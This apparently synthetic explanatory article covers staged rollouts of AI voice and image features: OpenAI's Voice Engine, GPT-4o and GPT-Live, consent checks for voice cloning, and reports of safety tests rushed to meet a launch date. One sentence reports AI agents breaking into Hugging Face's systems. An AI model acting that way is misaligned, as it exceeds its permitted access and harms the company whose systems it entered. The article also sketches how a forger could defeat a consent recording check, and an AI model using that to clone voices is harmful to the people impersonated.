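# Staged rollout of AI speech, image and video output: safety review and commercial launch pressure

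## What a staged rollout of speech, image and video output is

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a capability to successively larger groups, or with successively fewer restrictions. AI developers often do this when a model gains a new output modality, such as speech, images or video. A company might demonstrate a talking model in May, let invited testers and then a small group of customers use it over the summer, and open it to the public some months later. Going slowly is safer because a fault does less damage among a thousand users than among a hundred million, but it also gives rivals more time and makes subscribers wait for something the company has already advertised.

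### How a talking product works

The older design, called a cascade, is a chain of three programs. Speech-recognition software transcribes what the user says, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software reads the reply aloud. The first voice feature in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the replies were slow and stilted, and information could be lost between models. For example, a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice.

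A cascade also has to detect when the user has finished speaking. Older systems treated the turn as over after about 300 milliseconds of silence and then began to reply, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026). This worked well enough for spoken commands but badly for conversation. A cascade helps safety work because the reply exists as text before it becomes sound, so the developer can check it with tools built for text. *DuplexCascade* (2026), which proposes a more responsive version, describes the cascade as still the choice in most deployed systems.

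A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, without separate steps for transcribing speech and reading text aloud. One common way to build it is to cut sound into tokens, the numbered units that a language model learns to predict in sequence. Lu and colleagues report that Mimi, the encoder inside a voice model called Moshi, divides each second into 12.5 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens, so ten seconds of talk come to 1,000 tokens. The model then continues a conversation by predicting more audio tokens, much as a text model predicts the next word.

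OpenAI showed its own speech-to-speech model, GPT‑4o, in May 2024. GPT‑4o was then the company's main general-purpose model, and it handled text, images and sound in a single neural network. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's published report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI released this speech feature to ChatGPT users in stages from that summer, as Advanced Voice Mode. The product still took turns with the user and relied on silence to detect when to talk, so a short pause or a passing noise could make it respond at the wrong moment.

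A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. The term comes from telecommunications, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains it by comparing a telephone with a walkie-talkie. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and passes harder questions to a text model that works in the background. Lu and colleagues found that more than a dozen systems are presented as full-duplex, although their abilities differ substantially. In some of them, a separate controller stops the speech when the user breaks in. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test suite for these systems, also describes developers deploying chains, single models and hybrids of the two.

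Each of these designs leaves a safety team less time to check a reply than the one before, because the user may hear the first half of a sentence before the second half exists. An image model turns a written request, often with an uploaded photograph, into a picture, and a video model produces moving frames, sometimes with sound. Their output is easier to check than speech because the developer can inspect the finished file before the user sees it. Once the user has the file, they can copy it and send it to others.

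### Why a new output needs tests of its own

Much of a model's training carries over from one modality to another. OpenAI found that GPT‑4o mostly refused aloud what it already refused in writing. The remaining risk lies in what a voice or a picture conveys beyond the words. For example, a test that scores text will pass "I've had an accident, please send money" because the words are harmless, even when the audio is a fraud that copies the voice of the listener's daughter.

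Voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to make a synthetic voice that resembles theirs, can be used for impersonation. OpenAI had already identified this danger in an earlier product, Voice Engine. On rare occasions during testing, GPT‑4o began by accident to imitate the person it was talking to. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI responded by permitting only preset voices, which the developer chooses and supplies, and by running a second program that cuts off the output if the voice departs from the preset one.

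Speaker identification is a risk of audio input. A user could play a recording of a stranger and ask who is talking, which would expose private people to surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o to refuse such requests, but it may still attribute famous quotations, such as "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, regardless of who reads them aloud.

Emotional reliance is harder to catch because it can grow over months, and a test that checks whether a single reply breaks a rule will miss that growth. OpenAI observed early testers talking to GPT‑4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." The company thought such remarks looked benign but wanted to study the effect over longer periods.

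A serious worry with image and video output is sexual imagery of real people, such as when someone uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that technical filters may be unable to distinguish consensual from non-consensual content, or sexual content from other nudity.

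### The stages and what each one limits

Solaiman, a researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged release methods along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Outside researchers can examine a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over misuse. Companies launching consumer products divide the middle of this gradient into smaller steps. The table lists the usual steps in order.

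| Stage | Who has access | What the developer still limits | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | All outside access | Yes |
| Red teaming | Invited people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave | Numbers and purpose; the version is often unfinished | Yes |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations | Identity of users and permitted uses | Yes, by ending the arrangement |
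| Small user trial | A limited group of ordinary customers | Numbers and functions | Yes |
| Paying users | Subscribers | Usage quotas and functions | Yes, though customers lose something they pay for |
| All users | Anyone with an account | Quotas, functions and often model size | Yes for access, no for files already made |
| Developer access | Firms that build the model into their own products through an application programming interface (API) | Rate of use and permitted purposes | Yes, but those products lose the function |
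| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model files | Nothing it can reliably enforce | No |

Few launches follow the whole sequence. Red teaming usually overlaps with internal use. For example, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT‑4o, starting while the model was still in development. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. OpenAI released GPT‑Live to paid and free accounts in a single rollout, giving subscribers the full model and everyone else a smaller one, GPT‑Live‑1 mini. Developers had to wait for the API.

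For the trusted-partner stage, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service, where the provider can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. The developer may not choose these partners alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), in June 2026 the US government asked the company to limit its flagship text model, GPT‑5.6, to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and OpenAI did so.

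Limiting what a product can do can matter as much as limiting how many people can use it. GPT‑Live reached the public worldwide within one rollout, but it offered only nine preset voices and, at launch, no live video or screen sharing. A voice product that doesn't let users upload a voice may help an impersonator less than a voice-cloning tool does, even if the first has a billion users and the second has a hundred.

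Up to and including developer access, the model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can reverse these steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the principle that whoever controls the interface can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. The researcher Shevlane named this principle structured access. Revoking permission stops only future use, so a cloned message that has already been sent stays on the recipient's phone. Three weeks after GPT‑Live's launch, OpenAI added an inaudible watermark that lets its public checking tool recognise supported audio. The watermark helps people trace a recording but does not recall it. When the model's weights are open, the developer can no longer revoke access, because each downloaded copy runs without the developer. Solaiman notes that users can then weaken or disable safety controls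 such as content filters.

### What happens in a release review

A release review is the set of tests and approvals that a product passes before launch. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, its own staff and invited red teamers do the testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company "may solicit" input from other outside experts, but does not require it to.

The advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews tests and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. The group can recommend approval, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It cannot stop a launch by itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its growth, approve or reject the recommendation, and a board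 committee oversees the decision.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT‑Live for a narrow set of severe risks, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. That set does not include voice imitation or emotional reliance. OpenAI tested for both and describes its safeguards, but the card names no result that would have blocked the launch. The 2024 review of GPT‑4o did include persuasion as a category, whereas the *Frontier Governance Framework* now addresses manipulation mainly through monitoring after release.

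OpenAI publishes its findings in system cards, and its *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for voice and image products. The GPT‑Live card has the same date as the product announcement, so the public could read the evidence only after the company had decided to release the product. These arrangements may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to public release, with the same advisory group and board committee in place.

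### Four reasons for delay

Developers hold back an output for reasons of safety, server capacity, product quality or legal rights. A safety delay means that tests have found a danger or that the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI cites safety as its reason for holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model, in late 2026.

Capacity means computing power. A full-duplex model processes sound for the whole conversation, even when the user is silent, and a company may not have enough computing power to offer that to everyone at once. The cost of running the larger model might explain why free users of GPT‑Live received the smaller one, though OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. Quality problems are faults that annoy people but don't endanger them, such as GPT‑Live's non-native accent in certain languages. Legal rights include copyright. In the first small trial of Advanced Voice Mode,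 OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all, as one of its measures against reproducing copyrighted music.

The GPT‑4o card lists the singing ban in the same table as the safeguards against voice imitation, so a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about danger. A reader can sort such cases by asking what would lift the limit. More servers will fix a capacity shortage and a licence may settle a copyright problem, but neither makes a cloned voice safer. A small trial is harder to classify because it reduces both the load on the servers and the harm from a fault, so a company can truthfully cite safety for a limit it would have needed anyway.

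Opinions differ on how much a staged rollout achieves. Developers say that releasing in steps exposes faults before they can harm many people, and that real use reveals things laboratory tests cannot. Some insiders say the launch date comes first and the review gets whatever time remains. California made a similar complaint in a November 2026 lawsuit, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which alleged that OpenAI puts growth and speed before safety. Sceptics of withholding think delay achieves little when another company or a free download soon offers the same ability. Advocates of independent review want a body the developer does not control to assess the product too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a related case for giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems and staff.

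## Why developers say they release in steps

OpenAI calls its staged rollouts iterative deployment, meaning that it uses what it learns at each step to decide the next. The idea assumes that the developer learns something new at each stage and changes its plans as a result, and outsiders could in principle check both claims.

### The argument for stages

Developers find faults in use that they miss in testing, partly because some faults are rare. Suppose a voice model imitates its user once in every 100,000 conversations. A hundred testers who hold ten conversations each have about a 1% chance of hearing the fault. If the developer then releases the model to 10,000 customers who each talk to it once a day, the fault will occur about three times in a month, which may be enough for someone to report it. At a hundred million conversations a day, it would occur about a thousand times daily while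 the developer looked for a fix.

Customers also use products in ways that nobody at the company planned. *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, by the technology journalist Jason Snell (October 2026), describes the effects of OpenAI's decision to shut off three older TTS models in January 2027. One man's whole business, an app called Listen Later that reads saved articles aloud, depended on those voices. His customers, many of them visually impaired, had spent years listening to the voice they chose, and he was upset for them as well as about the technical work. No test before launch could have shown how attached people become to a voice over several years.

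The same episode helps explain why a developer would rather start with tight limits and loosen them than do the reverse. Withdrawing a function after release breaks things that customers have built on it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can add functions when it has safeguards for them. OpenAI (2024) listed this kind of controlled access among ten safety practices it described for the AI summit in Seoul.

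A preview can also give society time to adapt. A bank that identifies callers by their voices is vulnerable to voice cloning whatever OpenAI does, because criminals can use another company's tool. A convincing demonstration may persuade the bank to act sooner than a written report would. OpenAI made this argument about its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). It urged banks to phase out voice authentication and governments to explore policies that protect people's voices. It also called for public education about deceptive AI content and better ways to trace where a recording came from.

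The best reason for releasing a model in stages is that a developer can only guess from laboratory work how ordinary people will use it. If the developer kept the model in the laboratory until it was confident that the model was safe, and then released it to everyone, a wrong guess would affect all users at once. This reason applies even to a developer with no commercial interest in launching early.

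### Voice Engine from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and explained how it works in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model takes a written text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking. Using a process called diffusion, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result resembles that person reading the text aloud. OpenAI does not have to retrain the model for each new speaker.

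OpenAI first tested Voice Engine internally, on public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023 it showed the prototype to senior policymakers and discussed the risks with them. In September it used the model to give ChatGPT a voice. OpenAI says it launched the model only for this use because the technology presented new risks. The voices came from professional actors, whom the company had begun to select in May with help from talent agencies and casting directors.

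In November 2023 OpenAI began selling Voice Engine to developers as a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, which could, for example, read a website's blog posts aloud. Late that year it also started a private test with a small group of partners, who could use the model to clone voices they chose. OpenAI announced the test on 29 March 2024 and said it would not release the cloning tool widely for the time being.

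The TTS service and the cloning tool used the same model. Each of the six preset voices was itself a copy, made from a 15-second recording of an actor. This surprised the software developer Simon Willison (2024), who had assumed that OpenAI trained its voices on much larger samples. In a blog post also titled *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, he compared the method to prompt engineering, in which a user gets a different result by changing the input rather than the model.

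By November 2023 paying customers were already using a voice-cloning model, but OpenAI withheld the ability to change the recording it cloned. This counts in favour of staged release, since the company could sell the fairly safe function without selling the dangerous one. It also means that "released" and "withheld" describe functions better than models. The arrangement worked only because Voice Engine stayed on OpenAI's servers.

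Withholding the cloning function left some users' needs unmet. Some partners' projects needed expressive speech more than a particular person's voice. Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs for children, and Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, gave its users spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Other projects depended on cloning. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the original speaker's voice. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project. Preset voices could not have done that, and other patients like her had to wait or go to another supplier.

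### The conditions OpenAI set in March 2024

The partners agreed not to impersonate any person or organisation without consent or a legal right. They had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and tell their audiences that the voices were AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace recordings to their origin, and monitored how the partners used the model.

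Most of these rules relied on the partners' honesty. The watermark and the monitoring did not, but they work only after someone has made the audio. OpenAI therefore said that any broad release of such technology should also include two checks that act before any audio is made. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" that detects and blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. People not covered by the list would depend on the consent check.

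The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI first planned to offer the tool to as many as 100 developers, who would apply for access, but then shared it with about 10. A spokesperson said OpenAI scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. OpenAI is the only source for this reason, but the reduction is specific and went against the company's short-term commercial interest.

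The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), published by Fortune, that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's presidential primary. This made it a bad time to release a voice-cloning tool. But start-ups already sold voice cloning, according to the same report, and OpenAI had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before the announcement. The filing suggested that the company wanted to enter the market for voice assistants. A preview is useful to a company in that position because it advertises the technology while the company is still deciding how to sell it.

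In June 2024, the same month it postponed Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI described GPT‑4o's restriction to preset voices as consistent with its caution over Voice Engine. By then, the company's settled approach was to release speech output but limit users to preset voices.

### What OpenAI offers now

OpenAI has since begun to sell voice cloning. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, which builds a synthetic voice from a customer's recording. The wording implies that some customers already had it. OpenAI said that it limited the product to eligible customers to ensure safe use. It had previewed voice cloning with Voice Engine about 21 months earlier, but Custom Voices runs on newer models.

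The terms in late 2026 are fairly strict. A customer must contact OpenAI's sales team and get approval. The speaker then makes two recordings. In one, they read a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. OpenAI supplies this sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from the script. The other recording is the sample that the model copies, and it must come from the same person. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

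OpenAI has loosened some limits. An earlier version of the instructions in its *Text to speech* capped the voice sample at 30 seconds, and the current limit is 60. Approved customers can also use their cloned voices with GPT‑Live, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) promoted the model for telephone calls, among other uses. An impersonator would want a cloned voice that can make telephone calls, so approving customers matters more now than it did when the product only read text aloud.

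The table compares these terms with those of the 2024 preview.

| | Voice Engine preview, March 2024 | Voices from recordings, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About 10 developers | Eligible customers, through the sales team |
| Consent | The partner obtains it from the speaker | The speaker reads a fixed sentence aloud, and OpenAI checks that the sample has the same voice |
| List of prominent voices to block | OpenAI names it as a condition for broad release | The published instructions do not mention one |
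| Disclosure | The partner tells the audience that the voice is AI-generated | The customer tells listeners that the voice is AI-generated |

OpenAI has therefore put one of its two conditions into practice. It may also be meeting the other with a blocking list that it doesn't describe to customers, or it may think that condition doesn't apply yet because a product available only through its sales team isn't a broad release.

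The consent check has weaknesses too. The customer uploads both recordings, and the consent sentence is public, so a forger who had already cloned someone's voice with another tool could try to generate both. OpenAI's knowledge of who its customers are probably deters forgers more than the check does. The check also excludes some people with a good reason to use the product. One of OpenAI's own examples of the technology's uses was the young patient whose voice the doctors restored in 2024. She might not be able to read the sentence today, and a video from before her illness could not contain it.

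OpenAI has given customers wider access to synthetic voices that do not start from a recording. On 16 October 2026, it opened prompt-to-voice to all its API customers, menow.fr reported in *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description*. The customer describes a voice, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a medium pitch, and the system creates it. No consent recording is required because there is no speaker to copy. An organisation can keep up to 100 such voices. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for children's voices or imitations of named people.

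OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, bar customers from using prompt-to-voice to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and may not remove the signs of its origin. OpenAI also excludes the function from its indemnity, the promise to cover certain legal claims against customers. If a generated voice happens to sound like a real actor and the actor sues, the customer can't pass the claim on to OpenAI. Much as in 2023, anyone who pays can have a synthetic voice, though only approved customers can supply a recording for the model to copy.

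### How other developers explain their decisions

Meta and Microsoft each built a voice-cloning model and withheld it. Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 with a research paper and audio samples, but it did not release the model or its code, citing the risk of misuse. Microsoft presented VALL‑E 2 in 2024 as purely a research project and said it had no plans to build the model into a product or open it to the public. Its researchers wrote that any use with real speakers should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a tool to detect synthetic speech, which is close to the first of OpenAI's two conditions. Withholding the models avoided adding to the supply of cloning tools, but it also meant that neither company could learn from customers.

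xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies on an automatic check at the point of use. Its Custom Voices feature lets users clone their own voices from about a minute of speech, according to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech into a usable voice clone*. The user first reads a passphrase, which the system checks in real time. The system then compares the voice in that clip with the voice in the full recording. xAI says that this makes it impossible to clone an existing recording or another person's voice.

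"Impossible" is a strong word for a check that relies on software to detect other software's output. A live passphrase is harder to fake than an uploaded file, but someone with a fast enough cloning tool might still speak it in a stolen voice. Social Media Today, in *Custom voice models added to xAI's Grok toolset*, judged that the process "isn't foolproof" and asked what would happen to an employee's cloned voice after they left the company. A check during recording doesn't address that problem, because the employee did consent at the time. OpenAI and xAI agree that the speaker should take part in the cloning, but differ over whether the company should also approve the customer.

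Google has mostly explained its speech releases in terms of quality. When Google replaced the preview versions of its Gemini 2.5 TTS models, *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* presented better control of style, tone and pace as the improvement. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) introduced the next model to developers, businesses and everyday users in a single announcement, again emphasizing expressiveness and control. Google now also offers voice cloning through the Gemini API, described in its developer documentation under *Voice replication*.

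Google, then, can use "preview" simply to mean a product it is still improving. Anthropic may have used "beta" the same way when it introduced a voice mode in its Claude mobile apps in May 2025. Users can expect faults in a beta, but they can't tell from the label whether the company is looking for dangerous ones. An outsider therefore can't count a preview as iterative deployment in OpenAI's sense unless the developer says what it is waiting to find out.

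### What would count as learning from a stage

A developer has learned from a release stage if it can name something it found and a decision that changed as a result. GPT‑4's image input comes fairly close to this standard, although the feature lets the model interpret images, not produce them. OpenAI announced it in March 2023 but at first gave it to only one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app describes the surroundings to blind people. ChatGPT subscribers got access that autumn. The system card for that release describes the pilot, including the errors testers ran into and their wish to have people's faces described. That wish posed a dilemma for OpenAI, because a model that describes faces for a blind user might also identify strangers. The card also shows how the company limited the product in response.

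There is less evidence for Voice Engine. OpenAI's decision to cut its planned release from 100 developers to about 10 is documented, but the feedback behind it came from people OpenAI had consulted, not from customers who had used the tool. Policymakers were among those who advised caution, and OpenAI had been showing them the model since the previous summer. This supports the claim that early demonstrations help, but it does not show that using the tool revealed a fault.

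OpenAI also said in March 2024 that the small tests would help it decide whether and how to release the technology at scale. Its June update explained the model, repeated the partners' rules and restated what the company wanted from banks and governments. It did not report how often anyone had tried to misuse the tool, whether the watermark had worked or what had gone wrong in obtaining consent. When Salama announced broader access the following year, he gave detailed figures for the quality of the new models. For example, the text-to-speech model made roughly 35% fewer word errors on two standard tests, and a small speech-to-speech model was 18.6 percentage points more accurate at following instructions. The announcement's only sentence on the safety of cloned voices was about who could buy the product.

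GPT‑Live followed the same pattern in 2026. OpenAI had about two months of ChatGPT use to draw on before it offered the model to developers. In the September announcement, it reported that the model interrupted language learners almost 80% less often than older systems did and scored 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of full-duplex conversation. OpenAI clearly learns from its stages and publishes much of what it learns about quality, but it did not say whether it had observed any misuse, emotional reliance or voice imitation in those two months.

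There are fair reasons to publish less about safety. An account of how a fraudster got past the consent check would help the next fraudster, and partners may not want the public to read about their mistakes. But OpenAI could, without giving away methods, report how many customers it had turned down, how many consent recordings had failed to match the sample, and how many complaints it had traced to a cloned voice. It has published findings about abuse before, and in 2024 it pointed to a joint disclosure with Microsoft about state-backed groups that had misused its models.

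It's also possible that the Voice Engine partners had nothing alarming to report. That would not be very reassuring, because ten organisations that OpenAI chose for their trustworthiness and bound by contract are unlikely to include a fraudster. A trusted-partner stage can show whether a product is useful and whether a consent procedure is practical, but it can't show much about deliberate misuse, which comes from the people this stage keeps out. Red teaming fills part of this gap. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that, with the help of its outside testers, it had turned weaknesses in early versions of GPT‑4o into tests for later ones. This fully counts as learning from a stage, though it happened before any customer had access.

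Companies would often release in steps even if they learned nothing about safety by doing so. Businesses commonly sell new products through a sales team first, since large customers pay more and need more help. OpenAI says that it limits Custom Voices for safety, which is plausible, but its instructions do not list the eligibility criteria. Criteria based on the customer's identity and purpose would support the company's explanation, but criteria based on the size of the contract would not.

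The claim that releasing in steps gives society time to prepare is the hardest to test. In 2024 OpenAI told banks to phase out voice authentication, but it did not set a date or say how it would judge whether they were ready. The next year it widened access to voice cloning without reporting on their progress. The wait may well have helped some institutions prepare, but it was not a meaningful condition for release, because the public could not see how anything the banks did would change OpenAI's decision.

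A limit on access still reduces harm while it lasts, whether or not the developer learns from it, and OpenAI kept voice cloning from the general public for more than two years after the preview. But OpenAI gives what it learns as its reason for moving from one stage to the next, and it has published little of what it has learned about speech. Learning from use also can't replace testing before a launch. In May 2024, about a week after demonstrating GPT‑4o, OpenAI said it would need to add time for safety testing before its major launches.

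## Why insiders say the launch date sets the review

Before OpenAI promised more time for testing, some of its employees had complained about how it tested GPT‑4o. They and some former colleagues say that leaders choose a launch date and the safety team then fits its review into the time left.

It's normal for a company to set a launch date early, because engineers, servers and advertising all have to be ready on the same day. Safety testers also need a deadline, because they can always think of another test to run. The date becomes a problem if the company won't move it when the tests run late or reveal a danger. The review can then change details of the product but can't delay the launch. Employees may not find out whether a date can move until a test goes badly, and none of GPT‑4o's tests for severe risks went badly.

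### One week of tests before GPT‑4o

The fullest account comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests so that OpenAI could launch GPT‑4o on a May date its leaders had set. The three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The tests covered the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had published the framework only months earlier, and GPT‑4o was its first major chance to apply it. The testers finished them in a week, despite complaints from employees.

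OpenAI had also invited its staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before the testing began. One of the three said the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and that "we basically failed at the process."

Employees expected GPT‑4o to pass the safety review, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought. The model did pass, because OpenAI rated it low in three of the four risk categories and only just medium in the fourth, persuasion, and the company's rules at the time allowed the release of any model rated medium or below.

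A party invitation suggests that the leaders were confident the model would pass, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a test, since offices plan parties in advance. When everyone expects a model to pass, a week of hurried testing will probably lead to the right conclusion. But a company that gets used to hurrying may also hurry the tests of a later model whose result is less predictable.

### How the company answered

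OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to meet the commitments it had made to the White House the year before. She also said it would allow more time in future, but reports of hurried tests continued with later models.

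A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more detailed answer, also anonymously. He confirmed that the tests took place within a single week, which he said was enough time to complete them, but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed". He said the team had not skirted the tests and had the full support of top executives. Still, he called the process "not the best way to do it" and said his colleagues had agreed afterwards not to repeat it.

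Someone defending the company confirmed the main fact, so it doesn't depend on the anonymous critics. The two sides disagree about whether a week was enough.

The team had prepared for the shortage of time. In April, its representative told company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that the timing would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the finished model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

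OpenAI probably wouldn't have spent that much on the tests if it had seen them as a formality, and a week of testing is more useful when it has been rehearsed. But under the fallback plan, a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched and not the launch date, which supports the insiders' main point. The fallback also made the fixed date less dangerous than it would have been with only one version to release.

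How much safety the plan provided depends on how similar the two versions were. Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, and the final training can change how it behaves. If an earlier version falls far below a danger threshold, the finished one probably does too, and a week may be enough to confirm it. A model close to a threshold needs careful tests in its final form. GPT‑4o was mostly far below the thresholds. OpenAI found that it solved none of the university-level hacking problems with ten attempts at each, and failed all 100 trials of a task in which it had to copy itself and keep running without help. The exception was persuasion, where the text model had just crossed into the medium band.

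The preparations helped the Safety Advisory Group less than the testers, who could rehearse running the tests. The group couldn't interpret the results until they existed, and the team warned it that it would have little time to do so. If the group was meant to catch the testers' mistakes, the short reading period weakened that check even if every test was complete.

### Which tests the week contained

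Held also said that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". This was true, but it didn't address the complaint about the week of rushed testing, which looked for severe risks and used mostly text. For speech, OpenAI had to look for other problems, such as the model imitating voices or identifying strangers, and it relied heavily on outside red teamers who worked for months.

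The dates show how the two kinds of testing overlapped.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teaming begins on unfinished versions of GPT‑4o |
| April | The preparedness team and company leaders agree on the fallback plan |
| Shortly before launch | The team runs the severe-risk tests in one week |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT‑4o with text replies and demonstrates its speech |
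| Late June | Outside red teaming ends |
| Summer | A small group of customers starts to use Advanced Voice Mode |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, roughly ten weeks into about sixteen weeks of outside red teaming. From then, users could send text or pictures and get answers in text. Speech reached customers only after the red teaming had ended.

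OpenAI describes four phases of red teaming, with ten people in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. It doesn't date them, so an outsider can't tell how many phases had finished by the launch on 13 May. In the last phase, testers used Advanced Voice Mode on an iPhone, speaking to the model or showing it video and hearing it reply. Much of the work that remained after the launch was therefore probably about speech, which fits OpenAI's explanation for holding speech back.

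OpenAI's safety testing of its talking model lasted longer than one week because it included months of red teaming, but that red teaming doesn't prove that the severe-risk tests had enough time. In this case, at least, OpenAI treated the planned date for the text launch as fixed and met it, but postponed speech.

The severe-risk results that OpenAI published can't all have come from the squeezed week either, because one of the studies took longer than a week. To measure whether GPT‑4o's voice could change political opinions, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later. The company says it ran evaluations throughout the model's development, including "a final sweep before model launch". The week employees complained about may have been this final sweep. OpenAI could also have finished the voice study after 13 May, since it hadn't yet released speech.

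Outsiders had little chance to judge this at the time. When OpenAI launched GPT‑4o, it said only that the model scored no higher than medium in any category. It published the detailed results 87 days later. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models, assessed GPT‑4o only after the text version was public. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that the public had no meaningful assurance that companies were following their own safety policies. The delay in publishing the results supports his point, whether or not the week of testing was long enough.

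### What Leike and Saunders said

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. One of them, Jan Leike, had co-led its Superalignment team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team worked on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Leike resigned days after the GPT‑4o launch and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (Washington Examiner, 2024) quotes him more fully, as saying this had happened "over the past years". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

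Leike is a good witness to OpenAI's priorities because he was senior enough to see how the company divided its resources, and he gave up his position before he spoke. But he was describing a long decline, and he doesn't mention the week of tests in his published remarks. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which may have given him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, though he could equally have joined because he already thought badly of it.

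Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the criticism. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes his reply that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In April 2025, when an interviewer asked about the departures of safety staff, Altman pointed to OpenAI's track record. He said that the company learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes were relatively low. This argument for iterative deployment depends on someone having already checked that the stakes are low. For the most severe risks, that check was the purpose of the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week.

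In a podcast interview quoted by the Post, research engineer William Saunders described safety work that was repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to ship a new product on time. He also said he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

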